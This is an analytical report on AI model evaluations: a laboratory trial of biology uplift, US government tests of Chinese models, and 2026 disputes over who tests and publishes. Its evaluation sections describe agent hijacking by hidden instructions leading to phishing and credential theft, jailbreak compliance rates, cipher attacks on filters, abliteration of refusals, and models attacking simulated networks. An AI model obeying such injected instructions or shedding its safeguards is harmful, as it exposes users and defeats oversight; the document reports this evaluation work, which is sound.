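The trial had too few successes to distinguish a harmful tool from a useless one. A standard calculation on the nine successes gives a 95% interval of about 0.2 to 2.8 for the ratio between the two success rates. The main result is therefore consistent with language models cutting a novice's chances to about a fifth, nearly tripling them, or making no difference.

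If the models had doubled the success rate, from 6.6% to 13.2%, the researchers would have expected about ten successes in the group using them and five in the other. A trial of this size would have had only about a one-in-four chance of producing a statistically significant result. To raise that chance to 80%, the researchers would have needed about 320 people in each group, more than four times as many participants in total.

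The individual tasks give a little more information, because many more people succeeded at them. The group with language models did better on four of the five tasks. The largest gap was in cell culture (keeping cells alive and growing), where 68.8% succeeded with language models and 55.3% without. None of the differences was statistically significant. Hong and colleagues later pooled the tasks and estimated that language models multiplied a novice's chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That interval includes 1, which would mean no effect, and also allows for a moderate reduction or a large gain. They made this estimate after seeing the results, so it is better treated as a reason for another trial than as a finding.

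A 1.4-fold gain could still matter. If it applied separately to each of three steps, the chance of completing all three would be about 2.7 times as high, and the main result doesn't rule that out. But the steps of a real project are not independent, and a novice who fails one may never reach the next.

In the trial, models that beat experts on written tests did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers, so exam scores alone don't show how much a model helps in practice. The UK institute, by contrast, found an almost fivefold gain in writing protocols. The two studies used different tasks and measures, so they don't contradict each other, but together they suggest that much of the benefit may be lost when novices move from writing a plan to carrying it out in the laboratory.

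The participants used models from mid-2025, which developers have since replaced with stronger ones, so the trial cannot show how much help a 2026 model would give. It also cannot show what a trained biologist, or a small group with more time and money, would gain. A government would be mistaken to cite the trial as proof that current models are harmless, or the pooled estimate as proof that they are dangerous.

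### Guidance for the next trials

NIST's draft guidance on uplift studies, SP 2400-801, is open for comment until February 22, 2027. Its title covers uplift in general, not only dangerous uses. NIST does not list laboratory trials among the activities of the US center's chemical and biological team.

The trial by Hong and colleagues shows that the baseline is one of the most important choices in a laboratory study of uplift. Comparing AI with "the internet" was simple when search engines returned only lists of links, but many now put an AI-written answer at the top. If the control group reads those answers, it is using a language model too, and the trial will underestimate the effect. Researchers can block the answers, but then they are comparing AI with a version of the internet that fewer and fewer people use.

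Researchers must also decide who takes part and whether to train them. People differ in skill, motivation and experience with AI far more than two copies of the same model do. Random assignment balances these differences across groups on average, but in a small trial one group can still end up with more of the talented people. A novice who has never used a chatbot may ask poor questions and get little from a model that would have greatly helped a practised user. Training everyone to use AI makes sense if the trial is meant to find out what an attacker could achieve, but not if it is meant to measure what happens in ordinary use.

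Completing a whole procedure is the most relevant outcome for security, but when only nine people manage it, the result is weak evidence. Measuring partial progress gives more data, though that progress may not matter if everyone gets stuck at the same later step. A sensible trial would measure both and state beforehand which is the primary endpoint.

The hardest problem with trials is that they are slow. They need recruitment, safety approval and weeks of laboratory work, and the models may be out of date before the researchers publish. Testers can run question sets on the day a model arrives, but they learn less about the threat. Evaluators could run occasional large trials to find out which quick tests best predict the outcome, then rely on those tests between trials. A single trial with nine successes cannot show which tests are predictive.

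OpenAI said that it was investing in laboratory uplift studies that test novices on harmless proxy tasks, and that it had worked with Los Alamos on the role of AI in laboratories. Proxy tasks make a trial ethical and its results safe to publish, but researchers then have to argue that the skills carry over to harmful tasks.

### Whether to publish

Outsiders can check the trial by Hong and colleagues. With the group sizes and success rates, they can repeat the calculations above and decide whether "no significant difference" deserves much weight. For most government tests of unreleased models, they have at best a short summary, so they can't tell whether the questions were good, whether the testers tried hard enough, or whether a reassuring result came from a small sample.

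Publication can also help people who want to do harm, and the danger depends on what the evaluators release. A score reveals little, though a malicious reader could use it to choose which model to try. A full set of questions with expert answers would serve as a short course in the subject. A working jailbreak is useful to an attacker until the developer blocks it. Records of a model's most detailed answers would usually be the most dangerous material to publish.

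Evaluators can reduce the risk by delaying publication and leaving out detail. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic described the general types of attack after they had dealt with the main weaknesses. Readers learned, for example, that ciphers could defeat a filter, but not how to carry out the attack. However, an outside scientist can't repeat the test from such a description.

Software may offer a partial solution. NIST has announced a collaboration with OpenMined, an organization whose PySyft software lets researchers analyse data that they cannot see or copy. In principle, an outside biologist could use a similar arrangement to check the scoring of a confidential question set. The biologist would send in the analysis and receive only the approved result. NIST has not announced a plan to use the software for hazardous biology. Its stated aims are to protect intellectual property and privacy,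 and its examples concern effects on workers and productivity.

An office that also promotes its country's AI industry could remove some of the doubt about why it withholds information by publishing the type of test, the baseline, the number of participants or questions, and the margin of error. This would carry little risk because none of these details would teach anyone how to make a weapon.

### Nuclear and other classified tests

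Evaluators can publish the least about tests for nuclear risks, because governments keep much of the relevant knowledge secret by law. In the United States, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, tests models for these risks with the department's national laboratories. President Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024 assigned the NNSA the classified tests on nuclear and radiological threats.

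Anthropic has worked with the NNSA since 2024. According to Anthropic, the government supplied nuclear expertise and the company supplied technical skill. Together they built a classifier that separates worrying conversations about nuclear topics from harmless ones, such as a student's questions about how a power station works. It was 96% accurate in preliminary tests. Anthropic has since used it on real conversations with Claude and says early data suggest it works well. The company also planned to share the approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Such a classifier lets a company use the government's expertise without publishing the secrets behind it, but outsiders have to take its accuracy largely on trust.

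It is less clear who runs classified tests of whether AI models could help people make or use biological and chemical weapons. In his memorandum, Biden told the Energy and Homeland Security departments to plan these tests with the US center, and asked the Energy Department to set up a pilot project with facilities suitable for them. Several agencies with relevant knowledge sit on the center's TRAINS taskforce, but their membership does not show that they run their own tests.

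## US evaluations of Chinese models

Between September 2025 and November 2026, the US center published at least six evaluations of Chinese AI models. The evaluations test the models' security and compare Chinese and American progress over time.

### DeepSeek, September 2025

President Trump's AI Action Plan told the center to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models. The center began with DeepSeek, whose R1 model had made Chinese AI popular abroad early in 2025. NIST published the main results on September 30, 2025, in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. The center compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. The DeepSeek models and gpt-oss are open-weight.

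The center used 19 benchmarks, some public and some it had built with universities and other federal agencies. The best American model beat V3.1, DeepSeek's strongest, on almost all of them. The gap was widest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the American model solved over 20% more. Tom's Hardware noted that DeepSeek released a newer model, V3.2, the same week the comparison appeared.

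The center based its cost comparison on a single American model, GPT-5-mini. It cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's V3.1 for similar performance across 13 benchmarks, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). MeriTalk (2025) wrote that DeepSeek cost 35% more, but if GPT-5-mini cost 35% less, DeepSeek cost about 54% more (1 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 1.54).

The security results were worse for DeepSeek. In the agent-hijacking tests, agents running on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, followed the attacker's hidden instructions on average 12 times as often as agents running on leading American models. Hijacked agents in the simulation sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. NIST's announcement does not give the underlying rates, which could be 60% and 5%, for example, or 12% and 1%. It reports that R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests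 when a common jailbreak was used, compared with 8% for the American models.

The center also measured how often the models repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives, using its own set of politically sensitive questions because no standard test existed. DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" narratives as the American models, but the announcement again omitted the underlying rates. This difference matters more to a school or a newspaper than to a company using the models for accounting.

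In NIST's announcement, Commerce secretary Howard Lutnick drew the broader conclusion that "American AI dominates" and said the report showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The hijacking and jailbreak results are good reasons not to give a DeepSeek agent access to a company's email, but they are not evidence about French or Korean models, because the only foreign company whose models the center tested was China's DeepSeek.

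### Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI's next report, in December 2025, was shorter and less triumphant in tone. It found that Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, was the most capable Chinese model at its release but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. CAISI also tested the model with an expanded set of political questions in four languages. Its answers in Chinese matched about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points, compared with 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. Because the question set changed, these scores are not comparable with those in the DeepSeek report.

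In 2025 NIST warned that downloads of DeepSeek's models had grown by nearly 1,000% since January. The Kimi report found, however, that a month after release Kimi K2 Thinking had about a tenth as many downloads as DeepSeek R1 and less than a twentieth as many as gpt-oss at the same age. This means that gpt-oss, an American open-weight model, had at least about twice as many downloads in its first month as R1.

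The center changed its method for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it evaluated in April 2026. CAISI (2026) combined the benchmark results into one score per model with a technique from school testing called item response theory. The method assumes that every model has an ability θ and every task a difficulty δ, and that the chance of success depends only on the difference between them:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

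The center then put the abilities on a scale where each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, which gives GPT-5.5 about 14 times the odds. If V4 Pro has an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time.

To express the gap as time, the center looked for an older American model about as capable as V4 Pro and found GPT-5, then about eight months old. DeepSeek's own results suggested a gap of only two months. The center attributed the difference partly to its use of private benchmarks, and said it had fixed its list of benchmarks in advance. That makes its figure more credible than the developer's, though the figure still depends on how subjects are weighted. V4 Pro beat Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests but trailed it by 14 to 17 points on hacking puzzles, abstract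 reasoning and PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite programs in another language. The center gave five subject areas equal weight, and the lag would have been shorter if mathematics had counted for more.

V4 Pro also did better on cost than its predecessor. The center excluded American models that were significantly weaker on public benchmarks or significantly more expensive per token (the unit of text by which developers charge). This left only GPT-5.4 mini, and V4 Pro was cheaper on five of the seven benchmarks compared, with costs ranging from 53% less to 41% more. Because the center had excluded the expensive American models, a different reference model would probably have made DeepSeek look even cheaper. The center used the developers' listed prices, but a company that downloads the weights pays for its own computers instead.

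### The GLM-5.2 comparison taken apart

CAISI explained its choices most fully in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Z.ai, a Beijing company, released the model on June 16, 2026, and CAISI concluded that it was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. Its overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and its cyber ability to that of Opus 4.6, from February 2026. That implies a lag behind US models of about six months overall and four in cyber.

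These are some of the scores, in percent:

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (turning known software flaws into attacks) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
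| SMT 2025 (school mathematics contest) | 97.8 | 95.7 | 98.7 | 95.0 |

The size of the gap depends heavily on which American model is used for comparison. On the hacking puzzles, GLM-5.2 is 9 points behind Opus 4.8 but 31 behind GPT-5.5. On ExploitBench, the gap more than doubles if the comparison is with Anthropic's Mythos Preview instead of Opus 4.8. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview, so most customers could not use it. Including it makes sense for a government that wants to know what the best American laboratories can do, but not for a company choosing a product.

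The center accessed the American models through cloud services, but it downloaded GLM-5.2's weights and ran them on rented servers instead of using Z.ai's online service. This has little effect on the ability scores, since the center checked its setup by reproducing some of Z.ai's published results. It also used Z.ai's recommended settings, including a special prompt for the mathematics tests that a tester who wanted to embarrass Z.ai could have left out. Mathematics scores were 5–10% lower without the prompt.

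Safeguards make more difference. For the ability tests, the center ran the American models with the developers' separate filters off, though all the models kept their trained refusals. Customers get the American models with the filters on, so a hacker with an ordinary account would probably get less help from them than the table suggests. GLM-5.2 turned down most openly malicious questions but never refused during ten exploit-building tasks. It could therefore be more useful to some attackers despite its lower score.

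For the safeguard tests, the center turned the American models' filters back on and ran GLM-5.2 without any, as someone who downloads it would. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions much more often, and in more detail, than the American models. The test measured only whether a model answered and how fully, so some answers may have been wrong. The center warned that results from Z.ai's own service might differ, especially for security and safeguards. If Z.ai filters requests there, the gap would be smaller for its customers.

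All the American models in the safeguard tests (three versions of Opus, and GPT-5.5) were closed, so the models compared differed both in country of origin and in whether they were downloaded or hosted. To separate these two factors, the center would also have had to test an American open-weight model without filters. If that model had answered as many biology questions as GLM-5.2, buyers would have had reason to attribute the result to open weights rather than to Chinese origin.

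Anyone who downloads a model can remove its refusals, a procedure called abliteration. The center left the refusals in place and described its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

Some of the security findings were good for Z.ai. None of the 31 public hijacking attacks the center tried worked on GLM-5.2. When an automated system kept adapting its attacks to the model, GLM-5.2 resisted them for longer than other open-weight models did, but not for as long as the closed American ones. The DeepSeek report is therefore a poor guide to this model's security.

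### The joint test of Kimi K3

CAISI and UK AISI tested the next model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, together. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on July 23, a week after the model's release and before the date Moonshot had set for publishing the weights. The testers ran only some of their cyber tests because of how the model was hosted, and did not report on biology, hijacking or political content.

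On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The center had scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on the same benchmark earlier in July, so a difference of two or three points between reports may be due to chance or the setup. The gap to the strongest American models was much larger. They achieved arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker take over a target, on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 achieved it on none.

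The testers also had the model attack "The Last Ones", a simulated company network with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average, and the leading American models reached 28.5. TechInformed explained that these averages do not translate directly into a share of the work, because the later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge.

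The two bodies concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended business networks on its own once someone had given it access and told it to. They also listed what the simulation lacked, including active defenders and any penalty for setting off alarms. As in the GLM-5.2 report, they ran the American models with their filters off. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks.

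Because the UK institute took part, readers did not have to rely only on an American office. But the joint report kept the American framing of a race between the US and China, with a chart that plots Kimi K3 against a trend line for US models. The testers used only ExploitBench to place Kimi K3 on the chart, so they gave it a wider margin of error.

### GLM-5.3 and the tests by other organizations

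Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company said it would hold back the weights for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that NIST called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks so far and estimated that it was about four months behind the leading American systems.

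Other organizations also tested GLM-5.3, and their results show how much its apparent gap with American models depends on which one it is compared with. Anthropic ran it on ExploitBench and counted only complete, working attacks. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and the American model Mythos Preview in 56, a difference small enough to be chance (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). Irregular, an AI security company, found a wide gap with a newer American model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 simulated attacks at least once, while GPT-6 Astra had completed 9 of 10 in a separate, somewhat different assessment.

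Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in tighter controls on open-weight rivals, but its test made the Chinese model look strong, which does not help Anthropic market its own products. Anthropic's researchers also weakened GLM-5.3's refusals by abliteration and found that the model kept most of its normal abilities. This supports the center's caution about relying on an open-weight model's refusals for protection.

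The political measure is harder to confirm. *Model Audit*, a comparison of answers in English and Chinese, found that every commercial model tested, including those from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, was more favourable to Chinese leaders and institutions when asked in Chinese. Part of the language effect that the center found in Kimi K2 Thinking may therefore be common to language models in general. Yet CEIAS, a Central European research institute on Asia, found a stronger effect in Chinese models. Kimi switched to official Chinese messaging in about a third of its answers on sensitive topics and DeepSeek in about a quarter, even when the question was about another country. CEIAS asked different questions from the center, so its rates can't confirm the center's "four times" figure, but they do suggest that the center measured a real effect.

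### The argument over impartiality

Critics have three main complaints: the choice of American models, the promotional language, and the lack of similar reports on American companies.

MeriTalk noted that the center left xAI's Grok out of the DeepSeek comparison, although others had found that Grok produced misinformation and hateful language. Including Grok might have narrowed the gap on misleading answers if the questions had covered subjects where it did badly. The center did include gpt-oss, but the headline results compare DeepSeek with the best American model. In the scores the center published with its Kimi report, DeepSeek V3.1 beats gpt-oss on six of eight benchmarks and loses on the two cyber tests. Kimi K2 Thinking beats gpt-oss on seven. The claim that "American AI dominates" was true of closed models in September 2025, but someone who needed a model to run on their own computers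 had good reason to consider a Chinese one.

The language is easiest to criticize in the DeepSeek report. South China Morning Post's *Tech war* (2025) picked out the phrase "adversary AI", which comes from both the center's official tasks and Lutnick. When scientists call a test subject an adversary, they give readers a reason to doubt the rest of the work, even when the numbers are right. The later reports are much drier. They have sections on setup and margins of error instead of the secretary's statement that appeared in the first announcement, and they include results that don't help American sales, such as V4 Pro's lower cost.

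Defenders of the center can point out that it can publish results on open-weight models without breaking a confidentiality agreement, and that outsiders can download the same weights and repeat the public tests with the settings it describes. Readers have to trust the center on the results from PortBench and its own hijacking test, because both are private.

Buyers also need the information. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) reported on November 20 that Chinese open-weight models were already widely used across the American economy and that much of this use was hard to track. It attributed their popularity to low cost, easy customization and performance close to that of the best models, and found that the United States had no open-weight alternative at the price and performance customers wanted. That last finding fits the center's 2026 cost comparison better than its 2025 one.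 The committee also warned that the models' behaviour and security can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss, so a good benchmark score does not establish that a model is safe.

These defenses justify testing Chinese models and publishing the results, but they explain less well why the center hasn't published comparable reports on American models. The best counterexample is its work on agent hijacking in January 2025, when NIST described tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. An upgraded version resisted known attacks much better than its predecessor, but attacks designed for it succeeded far more often than the known ones. The center was willing then to publish an unflattering result about an American model. American models' scores also appear throughout the reports on Chinese models, but as the standard for the Chinese model to reach.

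American developers supply the center with versions of their models that have reduced safeguards, and the center also uses these versions in its comparisons, which show the developers' products ahead of a foreign competitor's. The companies gain from the public comparison while their own weaknesses stay confidential, though this doesn't make the scores wrong.

### Before and after June 2026

NIST continued to publish evaluations of Chinese models after the June 2026 order to stop public reports. On June 4, the newest evaluation on its list of updates was of DeepSeek V4 Pro. By November 24, it had added evaluations of GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, but none of American models. At least the GLM-5.2 summary, released on July 17, and the joint report with the UK institute came out after the order.

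The order cannot be the only reason for the imbalance, because the last evaluations of American models on the list are the joint tests with the UK institute from late 2024. By June 2026, the center had gone about a year and a half without adding another, although it had tested many American models in private. This is partly because the Action Plan directed it to publish evaluations of Chinese models, while its tasks include assessing American systems but don't require it to publish the results. Another reason is that its agreements with developers are confidential.

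A buyer can look up how well GLM-5.2 resists hijacking in a 21-page government report but will find no equivalent for the latest GPT or Claude. None of this is evidence that the center found serious problems in American models and hid them, or that its scores for Chinese models are too low.

The center could publish a full report on gpt-oss, an American open-weight model, without any company's permission, so confidentiality doesn't explain why it hasn't. It can download gpt-oss as freely as any model from DeepSeek or Z.ai, and it has already run it through many of the same benchmarks. Running the same hijacking, jailbreak and biology tests on gpt-oss, with no added filters, would also show how much of the security gap comes from open weights and how much from the Chinese developers.

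## The 2026 dispute in Washington over who tests and who publishes

The June instruction to stop public reports was part of a dispute that ran through most of 2026. Officials in the Trump administration disagreed about which agency should test the most capable American models, who should see the results, and whether testing should ever delay a release. Some events are on record, including an executive order, a letter from five senators and the removal of a page from a government website. Most of what outsiders know about motives comes from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously.

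### April and May: a dismissal and a deleted page

Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, took over as head of CAISI in April 2026. The White House removed him four days later, Transformer reported. Chris Fall replaced him. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal article from June, reports that some officials attributed the removal to the administration's feud with Anthropic. The White House did not give that reason.

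In the same month, Anthropic gave about 50 organizations access to Mythos, a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting serious software flaws. *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity*, an analysis by the law firm A&O Shearman, says that Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber "effectively" reshaped the administration's AI policy. Officials who had wanted the government to stay out of model testing now had to explain what it would do about a commercial product that could break into computer networks.

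On May 5, the Commerce Department announced CAISI's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. By the afternoon of May 11, the announcement's web page showed an error message, and the link later led to the center's home page. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) documented the change and reported that neither the department nor the White House had immediately replied. A month later, unnamed sources told the Wall Street Journal that White House officials had ordered the removal because they were still working on an executive order. Neither account suggests that the agreements ended.

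Trump was due to sign that executive order on May 21 but rejected the draft a few hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks, a venture capitalist and his former AI czar, raised concerns. According to a comparison by the lobbying firm BGR, the draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model, and the version Trump signed privately on June 2 reduced this to 30. Some people in the industry had wanted 14. Sean Cooksey, a managing director at BGR and former counsel to Vice President Vance, called the result a minor win for Sacks and the tech industry, since the rest of the text had hardly changed.

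### How Executive Order 14409 works

Trump set out the new testing arrangement in Section 3 of Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. He gave the Treasury, the NSA (acting for the Department of War) and CISA (acting for the Department of Homeland Security) 60 days, until August 1, to design it.

Their first job was to create a classified benchmark for "advanced cyber capabilities" and choose a threshold. A model that reaches the threshold is a "covered frontier model", and the director of the NSA decides which models qualify. Because the benchmark is secret, a developer has to ask whether its model qualifies.

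The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Suppose a company plans to let a group of banks try its new coding model on March 31, so that they can find holes in their own systems before criminals do. Under the framework, the company can ask the government whether the model counts as covered. If the NSA director decides it does, the company may give the government access from March 1, 30 days before the banks get it. The company and the government also choose together which "trusted partners" get the model early.

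The period of government access lasts at most thirty days and ends when the trusted partners receive the model. Trump set no interval between that date and the public release. A month of government access need not delay the release by a month, because officials can test a model while the company is still preparing to release it.

Commerce and NIST have only a small part in this. The three lead agencies must consult the commerce secretary, "through" the director of NIST, while they design the benchmark and the framework. According to BGR, the May draft had them consult the NIST director directly, so the final version formally added Lutnick. For the decision on a particular model, Trump told the NSA director to consult the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and other War Department officials. Neither Commerce nor NIST is on that list, and the order doesn't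 mention CAISI.

Trump also barred officials from using Section 3 to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. They can't, for instance, cite the framework as legal authority to forbid a release because a company declined to take part. This restriction applies only to Section 3, and elsewhere in the order Trump left every department's existing legal powers intact. The Commerce Department could therefore still restrict a model under export control law, and it did so that summer.

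Lawyers at A&O Shearman also expected companies to feel some pressure to take part, because a developer that stayed out might attract national security scrutiny or damage its reputation. Cooksey noted the industry's old fear that a voluntary system will later become compulsory.

### What the order leaves out

The benchmark covers only cyber capability. Biology, chemistry, nuclear weapons and AI agents that act without instructions don't appear in the text. A model that was mediocre at hacking but could guide a novice through a difficult virology procedure would fall below the threshold. Government tests for biological and chemical misuse still depend mainly on CAISI's voluntary agreements with developers. If the security agencies became the only part of government that companies took seriously, those tests could suffer even if nobody decided to cut them.

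The text also contains no criteria for choosing trusted partners, as A&O Shearman pointed out. A bank with early access to the newest model can use it to check its software, which makes the bank safer than its competitors for a few weeks. Officials will help decide who gets that advantage, and companies left out have no published standard to appeal to.

Trump didn't say what should happen if the testers find a serious danger and the developer wants to go ahead anyway. He also didn't require anyone to publish results. The agencies are to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", which could mean a detailed report or a phone call.

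The other main part of the order is about defence, and it gives security agencies some promotional work too. Trump told CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to AI security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. The Treasury was to work with industry to set up a clearinghouse that finds software flaws and coordinates repairs. CISA therefore helps to design the test for dangerous models and to spread the models that meet the threshold. This makes some sense, because a model that is good at finding flaws is useful to defenders as well. But moving the tests out of the Commerce Department does not by itself separate testing from promotion.

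### The instruction to stop publishing

About a week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the agencies carried out the order. In the statement the newspaper quoted, White House spokeswoman Liz Huston neither confirmed nor denied the instruction. She called Trump's AI agenda a "whole-of-government effort" and praised Cairncross.

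The same sources said the center was still testing models and working with other agencies. Two people familiar with its work told Transformer much the same in July.

The order was a victory for Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had wanted security to count for more in model evaluation. Some officials saw the halt as a sign that Cairncross and his allies wanted more control over testing. Others were annoyed with him because they thought the order had set up a new group to do what CAISI was already doing. In the same week as the order, the White House released a national security memo whose section on AI threats mentions security officials but not CAISI, according to Hindustan Times. The omission fits the view that the center was losing influence.

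### Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6

The administration made its most forceful decisions of the summer outside the new framework. It made Anthropic suspend access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, MeriTalk reported. OpenAI limited public access to GPT-5.6 after discussions with the administration. Transformer made the stronger claim that the administration delayed the model and then approved it. No law required OpenAI to obtain approval, and the president had just disclaimed any licensing power under his framework.

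The Commerce Department formally made the decision on Anthropic's models. CAISI is part of the department but seems to have had little to do with the decision. Fall reportedly either briefed officials on what the technology could do or was briefed on it himself, but accounts of his role give little detail. His staff appear to have tested a model days before it went offline, and he later held technical meetings with Anthropic. Transformer attributes the outcome to a struggle for influence among people close to the president, including Sacks, Bessent, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and several business leaders.

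The security and industry camps among the officials overlapped. Bessent had pushed for more attention to security in model evaluation, but he and Wiles also pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access. Ryan Baasch, deputy director of the National Economic Council, kept pushing for terms that suited industry better. If this account is right, the center's main weakness in the summer of 2026 was that its findings had little effect on decisions, whether or not anyone published them.

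### A framework that outsiders cannot read

Fall resigned in July after three months in the job. Stanciuc (2026), in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*, pointed out that this left federal AI oversight without a permanent head. Bennet (2026) reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* that Arvind Raman took over as acting director. Raman was also the new director of NIST, which had announced his confirmation on July 6 (NIST, 2026). He came from Purdue University, where he was dean of engineering. The center reports to the director of NIST, so Raman now held both the acting director's post and the post that supervises it.

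At the start of August, Axios reported that the White House had met its deadline for the voluntary testing framework. The administration did not say publicly what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. On August 3, Democratic senators Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Christopher Coons and Mark Kelly asked for an unclassified explanation of how the administration decides to limit access to advanced models. They wanted a reply within 30 days and were willing to accept a classified annex.

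The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued for government records under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September. The Office of the National Cyber Director, which Cairncross leads, later wrote to the group that it would not hand over key documents about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

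As a result, outsiders can compare the framework with the order only through indirect evidence. They can't tell whether the agencies added biology, how they choose trusted partners, or how much the center does. Press reports suggest that the center has some role. In July, Transformer mentioned reports that CAISI would have a "crucial" role in the voluntary standards then under discussion. In October, a Reuters report carried by the broadcaster CNA said the center had a role in the administration's framework for testing models before deployment. Both descriptions fit the order, which lets the lead agencies work with others "as appropriate", but neither includes details of the role.

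### The White House moves closer

On September 29, Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Within a week, Trump announced a new White House task force (CBS News, 2026, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*) and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. The task force began work in mid-October with a 120-day deadline and told AI companies to report incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

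Meanwhile, The Information reported on October 12 that three senior officials of the center, by then called CAISSI, would move to the White House and report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. Its source, a White House official, attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. A senior Commerce official said Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to co-manage the center six months earlier, which would be around the time of Burns's dismissal. If so, the Commerce Department helped start the change. Reuters relayed these claims in a report carried by CNA but could not immediately reach either side for comment.

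The Associated Press published the next account, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, on November 8. Two former government officials said that officials at the center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. This differs somewhat from the October report, which described a plan to move three people. The November report did not say how many people the informal arrangement covered. The White House did not answer the news agency's specific questions about the center.

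Neither report shows that the center has left NIST, and on November 24 it was still asking for public comments as NIST CAISSI. But an informal reporting line can still matter, because a scientist who briefs a White House official every week will soon learn which findings the official welcomes.

On December 3, members of the task force met the accord's six signatories and agreed on some dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By December 31, each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor model safety and announce how it will introduce its internal controls. These controls are meant, among other things, to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum internal standards are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies will aim to have an independent board committee review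 their compliance by then.

None of these milestones involves a government test. The companies will hire the auditors, and the Associated Press noted that AI companies can limit an outside evaluator's access or stop using its services. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology nonprofit, asked what role government testing has left if the largest companies are also encouraged to rely on internal teams and private evaluators. One answer is that a government body can compare all the companies on the same tests and doesn't depend on them for fees. The center could make such comparisons now, but only for companies that agree to cooperate fully, and the public wouldn't see the results.

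### What stopped

The Associated Press's November statement that the center "has stopped publishing its research" is too broad. The table compares the center's known output before and after the June instruction.

| Type of work | Before June 2026 | June to November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Public assessments of American models | Last ones in late 2024 | None |
| Public assessments of Chinese models | DeepSeek R1 and V3.1, Kimi K2 Thinking, DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 |
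| Public guidance | Draft on benchmark evaluations | Practices for AI incidents, draft on uplift studies |
| Confidential tests | Under way, some on unreleased models | Still under way in July, according to unnamed sources |

The pause was short for Chinese models. The Wall Street Journal's article appeared in the second week of June, and the GLM-5.2 summary came out about five weeks later, on July 17. The deadline for the testing framework had not yet passed, so the halt did not last until the agencies had finished. The public record does not show whether officials exempted Chinese models, lifted the instruction early, or gave a narrower one than the newspaper's sources described.

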